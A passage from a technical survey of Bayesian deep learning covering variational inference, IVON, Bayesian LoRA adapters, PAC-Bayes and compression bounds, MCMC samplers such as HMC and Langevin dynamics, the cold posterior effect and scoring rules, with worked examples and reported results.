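The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the weights after training, using the curvature at a single point. Variational inference instead adjusts the centre and width of the distribution during training, based on how well the network performs when noise is added to its weights. PAC-Bayes bounds use such a distribution to give a provable limit on the network's error on new examples. In both cases, the aim is to find a distribution Q that has low average loss and stays close to a prior P. The penalty for moving away from P is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P).

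### The variational objective

Variational inference looks for the member of a chosen family of distributions with the smallest KL divergence from Q to the posterior. The posterior contains the unknown number p(D), but this only adds the same constant for every Q. Leaving it out gives the objective

F(Q) = n E_Q[L(θ)] + KL(Q‖P),

where E_Q means the average over weights drawn from Q. The first term favours a narrow distribution around good weights, and the second favours one that resembles the prior.

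The most common family is the factorized Gaussian of mean-field inference, with a separate μᵢ and σᵢ for each weight. If the prior is centred on zero with variance 1/τ, each weight adds

½ [τμᵢ² + τσᵢ² − 1 − ln(τσᵢ²)]

to the price. Near a minimum, noise on weight i raises nL by about ½nHᵢᵢσᵢ², where Hᵢᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Hessian. The best width then satisfies

σᵢ² = 1/(nHᵢᵢ + τ).

The diagonal Laplace approximation uses the same formula, but variational inference averages Hᵢᵢ over the noisy networks, which makes it less sensitive to fine ripples in the loss. In the earlier example of a rippled bowl, the curvature varies between −9 and 11, but its average under noise of width 0.1 is almost exactly 1.

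Like the diagonal Laplace approximation, a factorized Gaussian cannot represent correlations between weights. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, their difference can vary widely. But independent noise wide enough to cover that range would also change the sum too much, so the best factorized Gaussian is far too narrow along the difference.

### Gradients through random noise

To minimize F, one needs to know how the average loss changes with μ and σ, even though the weights are random. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, solved this by separating the randomness from the adjustable numbers:

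1. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε, one number per weight.
2. Set θ = μ + σε, multiplying weight by weight.
3. Calculate the ordinary gradient g of the loss at θ.
4. Use g as the gradient for μ, and gε as the gradient for σ.
5. Add the gradients of the price, and update μ and σ.

Suppose the loss is 2θ², which has curvature 4, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The slope g is 4.4 for ε = 1 and 3.6 for ε = −1. The average of g is 4, the slope at the mean. The average of gε is 0.4, which is the curvature times σ, so the loss pushes σ down harder where the curvature is larger.

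Blundell and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their prior was either a single Gaussian or a mixture of a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one, which lets many weights stay close to zero. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified. Dropout, a common alternative, switches off random units during training.

| Method | 500,000 weights | 1.3 million weights | 2.4 million weights |
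|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Variational, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Variational, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

Larger networks did worse with the Gaussian prior, but with the mixture prior the method did about as well as dropout. Blundell and colleagues also ranked the weights of a trained network by |μ|/σ and set the lowest 95% to zero. This raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%, so most weights had stayed too uncertain to matter much.

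### Why weights return to the prior

The KL divergence from the prior is a sum over weights, so it can grow with the size of the network while the amount of data stays the same. Under a standard Gaussian prior, each weight with a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 adds at least 4.1 nats, so a million such weights add at least 4.1 million. With 50,000 training examples in ten classes, a perfect fit reduces the total log loss by only about 115,000 nats compared with uniform guessing, enough to offset the KL divergence of about 28,000 such weights.

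A simple model makes the resulting underfitting easy to calculate. Let a network have K pairs of weights and always output

f = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K)/√K.

Every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The n training labels are all 1, and the assumed noise variance is 1. For large K, the prior on f is close to a standard Gaussian, so exact Bayesian inference predicts n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 for 100 examples.

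Under a factorized Gaussian, the average of uⱼvⱼ is the product of the two means. For an average output of m, these products must add up to m√K. This adds at least m√K nats to the KL divergence, because each pair of means contributes half the sum of their squares, which is at least their product. The better fit lowers the data-fit term by at most nm nats. If n is smaller than √K, the best solution leaves every mean at zero. With a million pairs and 100 examples, the best factorized Gaussian predicts 0 instead of 0.99.

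The exact posterior gives the right answer by slightly correlating the two weights in each pair, which adds very little penalty. A factorized Gaussian can't represent these correlations. The theorem of Coker and colleagues describes the same failure in more realistic wide networks. Even the best possible solution fails this way, so better optimization can't fix it. Counting each example several times reduces the relative size of the penalty, but the result no longer approximates the original posterior.

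### IVON

By 2024, results like these had led many researchers to doubt that variational inference could work in large networks. IVON, the optimizer with which Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2, changed this picture. At each step it does the following for every weight:

1. Draw θ = m + σε, where m is the current mean, and calculate the gradient ĝ on a batch of data.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
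3. Update running averages g and h of the gradient and the curvature, with a correction that keeps h positive.
4. Move m by −α(g + κm)/(h + κ), where α is the learning rate and κ the strength of weight decay.
5. Set σ = 1/√(N(h + κ)), where N is usually the number of training examples.

The last formula is the best width found earlier, with κ = τ/n. In the example with loss 2θ², the two curvature estimates are 44 and −36, which average to the correct value of 4. Because single estimates are this noisy, IVON averages them over many steps. A typical setting keeps 99.995% of the old average at each step, which amounts to averaging over about 20,000 steps.

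Shen and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models on about 50 billion tokens. The largest had 773 million weights and reached a validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. The difference in loss is about 0.03 nats per token.

For a residual network with 26 million weights, trained on ImageNet, they also compared the mean weights with an average over 64 noisy copies:

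| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 6.6 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 3.8 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 3.5 |
| IVON, 64 noisy copies | 77.5% | 2.2 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from training with noise, since the mean weights alone were enough to get it. Averaging over the noise mainly improved calibration.

IVON's noise is also small. With a million examples and h + κ = 0.01, σ is 0.01, far below the 0.3 at which Farquhar and colleagues saw gradient estimates become erratic. Good accuracy with such narrow distributions does not show that they describe the posterior well. Sommer and Rügamer consider fully factorized distributions too restrictive and recommend sampling instead.

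### Noise in language-model adapters

Most recent work applies variational methods to the small adapters that LoRA adds to a frozen language model. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) trains these adapters with IVON and reports better accuracy and calibration than AdamW, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. BLoB, a 2024 method, learns a mean and a width for each weight in one of LoRA's two matrices.

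Researchers have also used weight noise to produce varied answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), combining the outputs of four models drawn from an IVON distribution improved the results of a fine-tuned 2-billion-weight Gemma model on several text-generation tasks. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), the noise helps a model explore different solutions during reinforcement learning. Lowering N widens the distribution and makes the solutions more diverse, so the width here controls exploration and does not estimate what the data leave uncertain.

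Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add noise to a finished adapter without training it further. Their method, TFB, searches for the largest noise that the adapter tolerates:

1. Rewrite the adapter's product BA so that the columns of B are perpendicular. Let sᵢ be the length of column i.
2. Add Gaussian noise of width σ/sᵢ to row i of A. Multiplication by B then gives the noise the same width σ in each of these directions.
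3. Measure the loss on 500 training examples.
4. Raise σ if the loss has changed by less than 0.3%, and lower it otherwise. Repeat for at most five rounds.
5. For a new question, average the predictions of ten noisy copies.

The second step of TFB ensures that pairs of B and A with the same product also get the same noise in that product. Adding equal noise to every entry of A would instead affect the model differently for each of these pairs.

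The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The last column uses BLoB's learned means but replaces its individual widths with TFB's single σ.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | With TFB | BLoB | BLoB's means with TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 13.8 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
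| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

TFB improved every adapter, but most of BLoB's advantage came from training its means under noise. BLoB's millions of separate widths did no better overall on these tests than a single number. On university chemistry questions, which were very different from the training data, TFB lowered the ordinary adapter's loss from 1.91 to 1.39. Guessing evenly among four options also gives 1.39, so the noise removed unjustified confidence without making the answers more informative.

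Shi and colleagues prove that TFB's search is equivalent to variational inference for some weighting of the KL penalty, if the loss is convex for small σ and the prior is wide enough. But they don't prove that a tolerance of 0.3% corresponds to the weighting in Bayes' rule. For an adapter with 2 million noisy weights and 10,000 training examples, the quadratic approximation with a wide prior implies that the variational objective with that weighting is smallest when noise raises the loss by the number of noisy weights divided by twice the number of examples, or 100 nats per example. The approximation can't hold for a rise that large, but if the training loss is 0.1, TFB stops at a rise of 0.0003 nats. The tolerance therefore determines the size of the error bars, and TFB uses the adapter's robustness to noise as a measure of uncertainty.

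Samplawski and colleagues compared several Bayesian methods, though not IVON, and found BLoB, TFB and their own method, ScalaBL, the most promising. With a rank-8 adapter, ScalaBL adds noise to only eight numbers per adapted matrix. TFB and ScalaBL did well when the model had to choose which examples to have labelled. But for calibration on familiar kinds of questions, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB, and it needs one run of the model per question instead of ten.

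### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory, which began with work by David McAllester in the late 1990s, gives a guarantee about new examples. Let L̂ be a network's error rate on n training examples, drawn independently from some distribution, and let L be its error rate over that whole distribution. Choose P without looking at the examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

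E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, for example 0.05, and not a perturbation. Any loss between 0 and 1 can replace the error rate. The bound holds for every Q simultaneously, so Q can be chosen after seeing the data and doesn't need to approximate the posterior. Choosing Q this way makes it easier to fit the data by chance, and the KL term raises the bound to account for this.

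Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with the same width σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance r apart. For weights θ drawn from Q, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

(|θ − μ_P|² − |θ − μ_Q|²)/(2σ²).

Substituting θ = μ_Q + σε gives r²/(2σ²) plus a term proportional to ε, which averages to zero. Therefore

KL(Q‖P) = r²/(2σ²).

This formula does not include the number of weights, so its value can be small even for a network with a billion weights if training moved them only a short distance compared with σ.

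With 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a distance of r = 5, the KL term is 5,000 nats if the network tolerates noise with σ = 0.05. The square root is then 0.22. If the network makes 3% errors on the training data under this noise, its average error on new examples is at most about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common classes. If the network tolerates only σ = 0.005, the KL term is 500,000 nats and the square root is 2.24. The bound then gives no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

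A flat loss helps here because it allows a larger σ. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make the bound uninformative without changing the network's outputs, but the bound still holds.

### Dziugaite and Roy's bound

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the mean and width of a factorized Gaussian to minimize the bound. This procedure is nearly the same as Blundell and colleagues', but it uses a different formula for the complexity penalty.

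They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data and are much closer to the trained weights than zero is. If the initial weights in the last example form a vector of length 20, and training moves them 5 units at a right angle to it, centring the prior on zero instead raises the KL term from 5,000 to 85,000 nats and the bound from 25% to 95%.

| Measure | True labels, 471,000 weights | True labels, 2.4 million weights | Random labels, 472,000 weights |
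|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, trained network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error, noisy network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| Bound on the noisy network's error | 16.1% | 22.3% | empty (1.352) |
| KL(Q‖P), in nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |

The bound was roughly five to six times the measured error, but it distinguished networks that had learned a rule from one that had memorized random labels. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the theorem that is tighter when the training error is small. The square-root formula would give about 24% for the smaller network. A simple test on held-out images gives a tighter limit of about 3%, so the PAC-Bayes bound is more useful for studying why networks generalize than for certifying this classifier.

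The 16.1% bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. Some sets of weights in Q could do much worse than the average, but a random draw has at most a 50% chance of an error rate above 32.2%. The theorem covers neither the worst perturbation nor the trained network without noise.

The bound also averages over inputs from the training distribution. In the two-weight model, the input (2, 5) never occurs in training, so the bound can be good even with an error bar of 4.9 on that prediction. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how often a network is wrong overall, but it does not identify the inputs for which the weights leave the answer uncertain.

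### Compression bounds for language models

PAC-Bayes bounds can also apply to a single network without noise in its weights if it has a short description. Let P assign each network with a description of b bits a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ. If Q puts all its probability on one such network, KL(Q‖P) is about b ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit.

For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight, the complexity term is 19 billion nats, so the square-root bound would be vacuous with fewer than about 10 billion independent examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds that standard methods usually give to the enormous number of parameters. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained useful bounds for language models by restricting training to a small random subspace and compressing the result.

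Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) report the latest bound values in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tuned models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. The base model is fixed before they see the examples, so only the description of the adapter counts towards the bound's complexity term.

Their most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, learns between one and four numbers per layer. In a model with 32 layers, one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Decoding these numbers also requires a scale factor of 16 bits. Storing a separate factor for every layer would bring the total to 576 bits, whereas sharing one among all layers brings it to 80. Recording the length of the description adds 11 bits to the shorter version, for a price of 63 nats. With their smallest dataset, of 792 examples, the square-root term is then about 0.21, compared with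 0.51 for the longer description. (Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula.)

On BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 examples, they obtained these results for five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights:

| Adapter | Bound on the error rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 100% (empty) | lowest |
| LoRA-GT | 16.9% to 22.6% | 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA |

The ordinary adapters needed 0.8 to 28 million bits, too many even for this much data. An 80-bit adapter adds only about one percentage point to the bound at this sample size, so most of the remaining 17% to 23% must come from the judge's errors on the training examples, and more data would barely lower the bound.

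The size of the base model mattered less than the length of the adapter's description. For the smaller datasets, 2-bit numbers gave the best bounds on average. For the larger ones, 4-bit numbers did better, because the extra bits added little to the bound and rounding to 2 bits caused more errors. These guarantees apply to one fixed judge and one source of answers. If developers change the model being judged, its system prompt or the kind of prompts users send, they must recalculate the bound with new examples.

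## Sampling the posterior with Markov chains

The Laplace approximation and variational inference both assume a shape for the posterior, usually a Gaussian around one trained network. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this assumption by repeatedly changing the weights according to a random rule, chosen so that in the long run the chain visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Saving the weights at intervals gives a collection of networks, and averaging their predictions approximates the Bayesian prediction.

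### How a chain samples a distribution known only up to a constant

The posterior can be written as exp(−U(θ))/Z, where

U(θ) = nL(θ) − log p(θ).

U is easy to calculate for any given weights, but Z is the intractable integral p(D). The simplest chain, random-walk Metropolis, never needs Z:

1. From the current weights θ, propose θ′ = θ + a small random step.
2. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, exp(U(θ) − U(θ′))).
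3. Otherwise stay at θ and count it again.

The acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of two posterior densities, so Z cancels. To see why the rule works, suppose point A is three times as probable as point B. The chain accepts every proposed move from B to A and a third of those from A to B. If it spends three times as long at A as at B, it makes equally many moves each way, so the proportions don't change.

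Random steps are very inefficient for large networks because nearly all of them raise U. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) shows that the step size must shrink as 1/√d and that the chain works best when it accepts about 23% of proposals. Because the chain wanders back and forth, the number of steps it then needs to produce an independent sample grows in proportion to d.

### Langevin sampling and mini-batches

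Langevin sampling adds a downhill pull to the random step:

θ ← θ − h∇U(θ) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise, with one number per weight. This is gradient descent with noise of a particular size. In a direction where U has curvature a, the correct variance is 1/a. Each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ha and adds noise with variance 2h, so the variance settles at

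1 / [a(1 − ha/2)].

With ha = 0.1, the sampled distribution is about 5% too wide by variance. With ha above 2, the chain diverges.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, estimates ∇U from a batch of B examples. It multiplies the batch's summed gradient by n/B and adds the gradient of −log p(θ). Using a batch adds noise with variance h²V, where V is the variance of the estimate of ∇U. For small enough h, this is negligible compared with the deliberate noise, whose variance is 2h.

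The step size may have to be very small. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, batch noise raises the sampled variance by a fraction of about ha × n/(2B), or 250ha, in a direction where the variance of a single example's gradient equals the curvature of the average loss. The two are equal at a minimum when the model's probabilities are correct. Keeping the increase below 5% requires ha below 0.0002, a step 500 times smaller than with the full gradient. Each step uses 500 times fewer examples, so the batches save no computation. Larger steps do save computation, but they make the sampled distribution too wide.

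### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) reduces the wandering by giving the weights momentum, like a particle sliding over the surface U. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number per weight.
2. Simulate the motion with many "leapfrog" steps of size ε. Each consists of m ← m − (ε/2)∇U(θ), then θ ← θ + εm, then m ← m − (ε/2)∇U(θ) again.
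3. Compare the energy E = U(θ) + ½|m|² at the start and the end, and accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)).
4. If the test fails, return to the starting weights.

An exact simulation would keep E constant, so every proposal would be accepted. The leapfrog error in E is proportional to ε². Smaller steps raise the acceptance rate but require more gradient evaluations to cover the same distance.

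*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) recommends a total travel time of πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. For a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, this is a quarter of an oscillation. The final position then depends only on the random momentum, so the sample is independent of the previous one.

HMC normally uses the whole training set for the gradients and for the acceptance test. Suppose the change in loss between the start and end of a trajectory varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. An estimate of the total change for 50,000 examples from a batch of 100 would then have an error of about 500 nats, while the acceptance test depends on differences of about 1 nat.

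### Steep directions, flat directions and dimension

The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest one determines how far the chain has to travel. Leapfrog becomes unstable when ε exceeds 2/√a, where a is the largest curvature of U. Consider a network with λmax = 100, 50,000 training examples, a prior variance of 1 and some completely flat directions. The largest curvature of U is about 5 million, so ε must stay below 0.0009. In the flat directions, a quarter oscillation takes time π/2, or at least 1,750 leapfrog steps. Langevin sampling is much slower. Its step h must stay below 0.0000004, so its position along a flat direction remains strongly correlated for about 2.5 million steps.

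The acceptance rate of HMC also falls as the number of weights grows, because small energy errors from many directions add up. For a distribution made of d independent, identical parts, *Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms with sequential proposals* (2019) describes the total error as roughly Gaussian, with mean με⁴d and variance 2με⁴d, where ε is the step size and μ depends on the distribution. If a sampler accepts 65% of proposals, multiplying d by 100 without changing ε lowers its acceptance rate to about 6 in a million.

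Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010) proved in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* that ε must shrink as d^(−1/4) to keep the acceptance rate steady, and found that a rate of 65.1% makes the best use of computation. The number of gradients per sample grows only as d^(1/4), so going from 10,000 to 100 million weights multiplies it by 10. The same increase multiplies the computation for a random walk by 10,000, not counting the extra computation needed to run a larger network.

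These results assume a smooth U. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) notes that the standard guarantees for leapfrog's accuracy depend on this smoothness, but ReLU units have a kink at zero. Izmailov and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative, which raised acceptance rates without harming the network's performance. Their image classifier still needed tiny steps. The average acceptance probability was 72% for ε = 0.00001, 46% for 0.00005 and 22% for 0.0001.

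### Separate modes and symmetric copies

A posterior can have many modes, which are separate regions of high probability. Suppose every path between two modes passes through weights where the loss is higher by 0.01 nats per example. With 50,000 examples, the posterior density there is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. A chain will practically never cross the region between the modes unless that region has enormously more volume than the modes do.

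Many of these modes are copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of h units therefore has h! equivalent orderings, which is 3.6 million for 10 units and about 10¹⁵⁸ for 100. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives all the copies equal probability. Averaging predictions over every copy gives the same result as averaging over one, so a chain doesn't need to visit the others.

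Modes that make different predictions do matter. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) used Langevin sampling on fully connected networks and found metastability in those with more than about five hidden layers. A metastable chain can stay in one region for a very long time before moving on, so it may appear to have converged when it hasn't.

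Researchers usually check convergence by running several chains from different starting points. A common statistic, R̂, compares the variance of the pooled samples to the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range. Suppose two chains find the same function but with two hidden units swapped, so that one weight is near 1 in the first chain and near 3 in the second, with a variance of 0.01 in each. R̂ for that weight exceeds 100, even though the chains' predictions agree.

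Checking R̂ on the predictions avoids this false alarm, but the chains can agree even when they have all missed the same important region. Sommer and Rügamer consider both checks problematic for neural networks and call for new ones.

### The reference experiment

Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample the posteriors of real networks as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. They used a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR images and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers for the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. For CIFAR-10, they ran three chains on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 240. The run needed over 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

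The chains' predictions agreed much better than their weights did. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains had not covered the same regions of weight space. For most weights, the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's, which means the data had barely constrained those weights individually.

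The chains also moved through regions that no single Gaussian could describe. In a two-dimensional slice through three samples from one chain, each sample lay in a separate, apparently isolated mode. The modes were probably connected through dimensions outside the slice, since the chain had moved between them.

The table compares HMC with cheaper methods on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC chose the same class. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two. The last column is for images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

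| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |

SGLD nearly matched HMC's accuracy but predicted a different class from HMC for 8.5% of the images. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a method has sampled the posterior correctly. The HMC chains' predictions also differed from each other on 6% of images, so HMC was not an exact reference.

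HMC did worst on corrupted images, though uncertainty estimates are supposed to help most with unfamiliar inputs. The two-weight model suggests a possible reason. Because the data barely constrain θ₂, a corruption that makes x₂ large adds a large random amount to each sampled network's output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights keeps θ₂ near zero, which limits this effect.

The choice of prior made little difference to accuracy on familiar data. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. This is consistent with the two-weight model, where the prior had a large effect only for an input unlike the training data.

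### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had questioned whether the posterior was worth sampling at all. They introduced a temperature T and sampled from a distribution proportional to

exp(−U(θ)/T).

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T concentrates it around the best-fitting weights. At T = 0.1, the result is the same as if every training example appeared ten times and the Gaussian prior had a tenth of its variance.

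With a mini-batch sampler and a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, predictions at T = 1 were worse than those of a single trained network, but they improved greatly when T was below 0.1. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the model and prior were right, T = 1 should be best on average, so the results suggested a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

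Wenzel and colleagues tested these explanations. On small networks with data generated from the model itself, their sampler agreed with HMC and T = 1 was best, as theory requires. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on the real data. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a typical image network drawn from it assigned most of the training images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect either.

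Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in the original code. Randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image provide extra evidence, but the formula for U still counts only n examples. Lowering T partly makes up for this. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) lists several later studies showing that augmentation is enough to produce the effect.

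But augmentation cannot explain the original IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and loss on the same task, but they used a different sampler, HMC, and a prior variance at least 40 times smaller. Either change could explain the difference in results.

Sommer and Rügamer also attribute part of the effect to the likelihood used for classification. Raising the right label's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its likelihood by only 1.1, which is weak evidence if the labels are almost never wrong. At T = 0.1, the factor becomes 2.6. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) adds that selecting clear examples for a dataset explains only part of the effect, and that the conditions in which the effect appears are hard to identify.

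Although the effect disappears without augmentation, an ordinary network trained with augmentation can still be more accurate than sampling without it. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary network reached 92.2% accuracy with augmentation, while Izmailov and colleagues' HMC reached 89.6% without it. The two networks and training sets differed somewhat.

### Microcanonical samplers

Microcanonical Langevin sampling changes the motion itself. The particle always moves at speed 1, and the gradient only turns it:

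dθ = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [ ∇log p(θ | D) dt/(d − 1) + η dW ]

Here u is the direction of motion, a vector of length 1. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes any change along u, so the speed stays constant. The last term adds random turns of strength η.

The factor 1/(d − 1) steers the particle towards the typical set, the shell that contains nearly all the probability. For a standard Gaussian, the gradient at distance r from the centre has length r, so a particle moving perpendicular to the gradient turns at a rate of r/(d − 1). Moving around a circle of radius r at speed 1 requires a turning rate of 1/r. These rates are equal at r = √(d − 1), which is the most probable distance from the centre.

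*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to mini-batches. Batch noise could replace the original sampler's random turns, the term η dW, without causing bias if it were equally strong in all directions, but real batch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. On a stretched ten-dimensional Gaussian, the paper's measure of squared bias was 0.003 with equal noise and 0.245 with unequal noise.

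The remedy keeps a running estimate of the gradient noise for each weight and rescales the weights to make the noise more even. This lowered the bias from 0.245 to 0.038. It cannot fully correct for correlated noise because it treats each weight separately.

The rescaled sampler still diverged on an image classifier with 428,000 weights, so Sommer and colleagues added a safeguard based on energy. Exact motion would conserve the sampler's energy, which means that any change in it measures the numerical error of a step. Their final method, pSMILE, does the following:

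1. Take a step and calculate the energy error.
2. Compare its size with a distribution fitted to recent errors.
3. If it is above the 98th percentile, undo the step and reset the momentum to zero.
4. Lower the step size by 2% after an unusually large error, and raise it by 2% after an unusually small one.

Undoing a step in this way resembles HMC's acceptance test but doesn't guarantee that the samples follow the correct distribution. Sommer and colleagues chose it because a proper test would reject nearly every step in a large network.

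With equal numbers of passes through the data, the rescaled mini-batch sampler roughly matched the full-data version on two of three small regression tasks. On the third, its average log density for the correct answers was 2.02, compared with 2.20 for the full-data version and only 1.06 for an older mini-batch method that adds momentum to SGLD.

### Is sampling now practical?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that it is. In their position paper, they claim that once ordinary training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes about as long as the training did. With earlier methods and software, they say, it took 10 or 100 times as long. They support the case with results from several studies:

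| Model and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Loss | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Loss | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Loss | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
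| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights in total | 218 million | AUC for unfamiliar inputs | 80% (one network) | 95% |
| | | Loss on English text | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Sampling usually did better, but the language model's loss on English text was worse. That experiment also kept about 97% of the model's weights fixed. It compared sampling with a single fine-tuned network, so part of the gain in recognizing unfamiliar inputs may have come from averaging several networks.

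Developers of such samplers wrote the paper, and the first two models in the table come from the study that introduced pSMILE. In that study, a cyclical version of SGLD did slightly better than pSMILE on ResNet-18, with a loss of 0.258 compared with 0.260. The result therefore supports mini-batch sampling more than it does the microcanonical method.

The claim about compute also refers to more limited sampling than the reference experiment, which needed about 120,000 times as many passes through the data as ordinary training. A chain that runs only as long as training cannot explore nearly as far. Sommer and Rügamer accept that each chain stays in a local region, and recommend running many in parallel from separately trained networks. They also favour omitting the acceptance test, because they expect poor starting points and too few samples to cause larger errors than the step size does.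 They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in practice.

Klein described MCMC in 2025 as scaling poorly. He also found that the choice of activation function strongly affected whether sampling and variational training converged.

Even if sampling were fast, using the samples would still be slow, because each prediction requires running every saved network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as long as running one network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They propose saving all the samples to disk and then compressing them into a smaller set. For language models, they expect sampling to help most in tasks with definite answers, such as classification, and consider its value for open-ended text unclear.

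## Ensembles and tests of uncertainty estimates

Nobody can check an approximate posterior for a large network against the true one. Even the long HMC runs on CIFAR-10, the closest thing to a reference, did not fully agree. Researchers therefore judge uncertainty estimates by the resulting predictions, which also lets them compare Bayesian methods with methods that do not try to approximate a posterior.

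### How to score a probability

The log predictive density is the average log-probability that a method gives to the right answers on m test examples. If the method averages over S sets of weights, this is

(1/m) Σᵢ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₛ) ],

which is the test loss with its sign reversed. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast can beat the true probabilities on average. The Brier score is also proper. It averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

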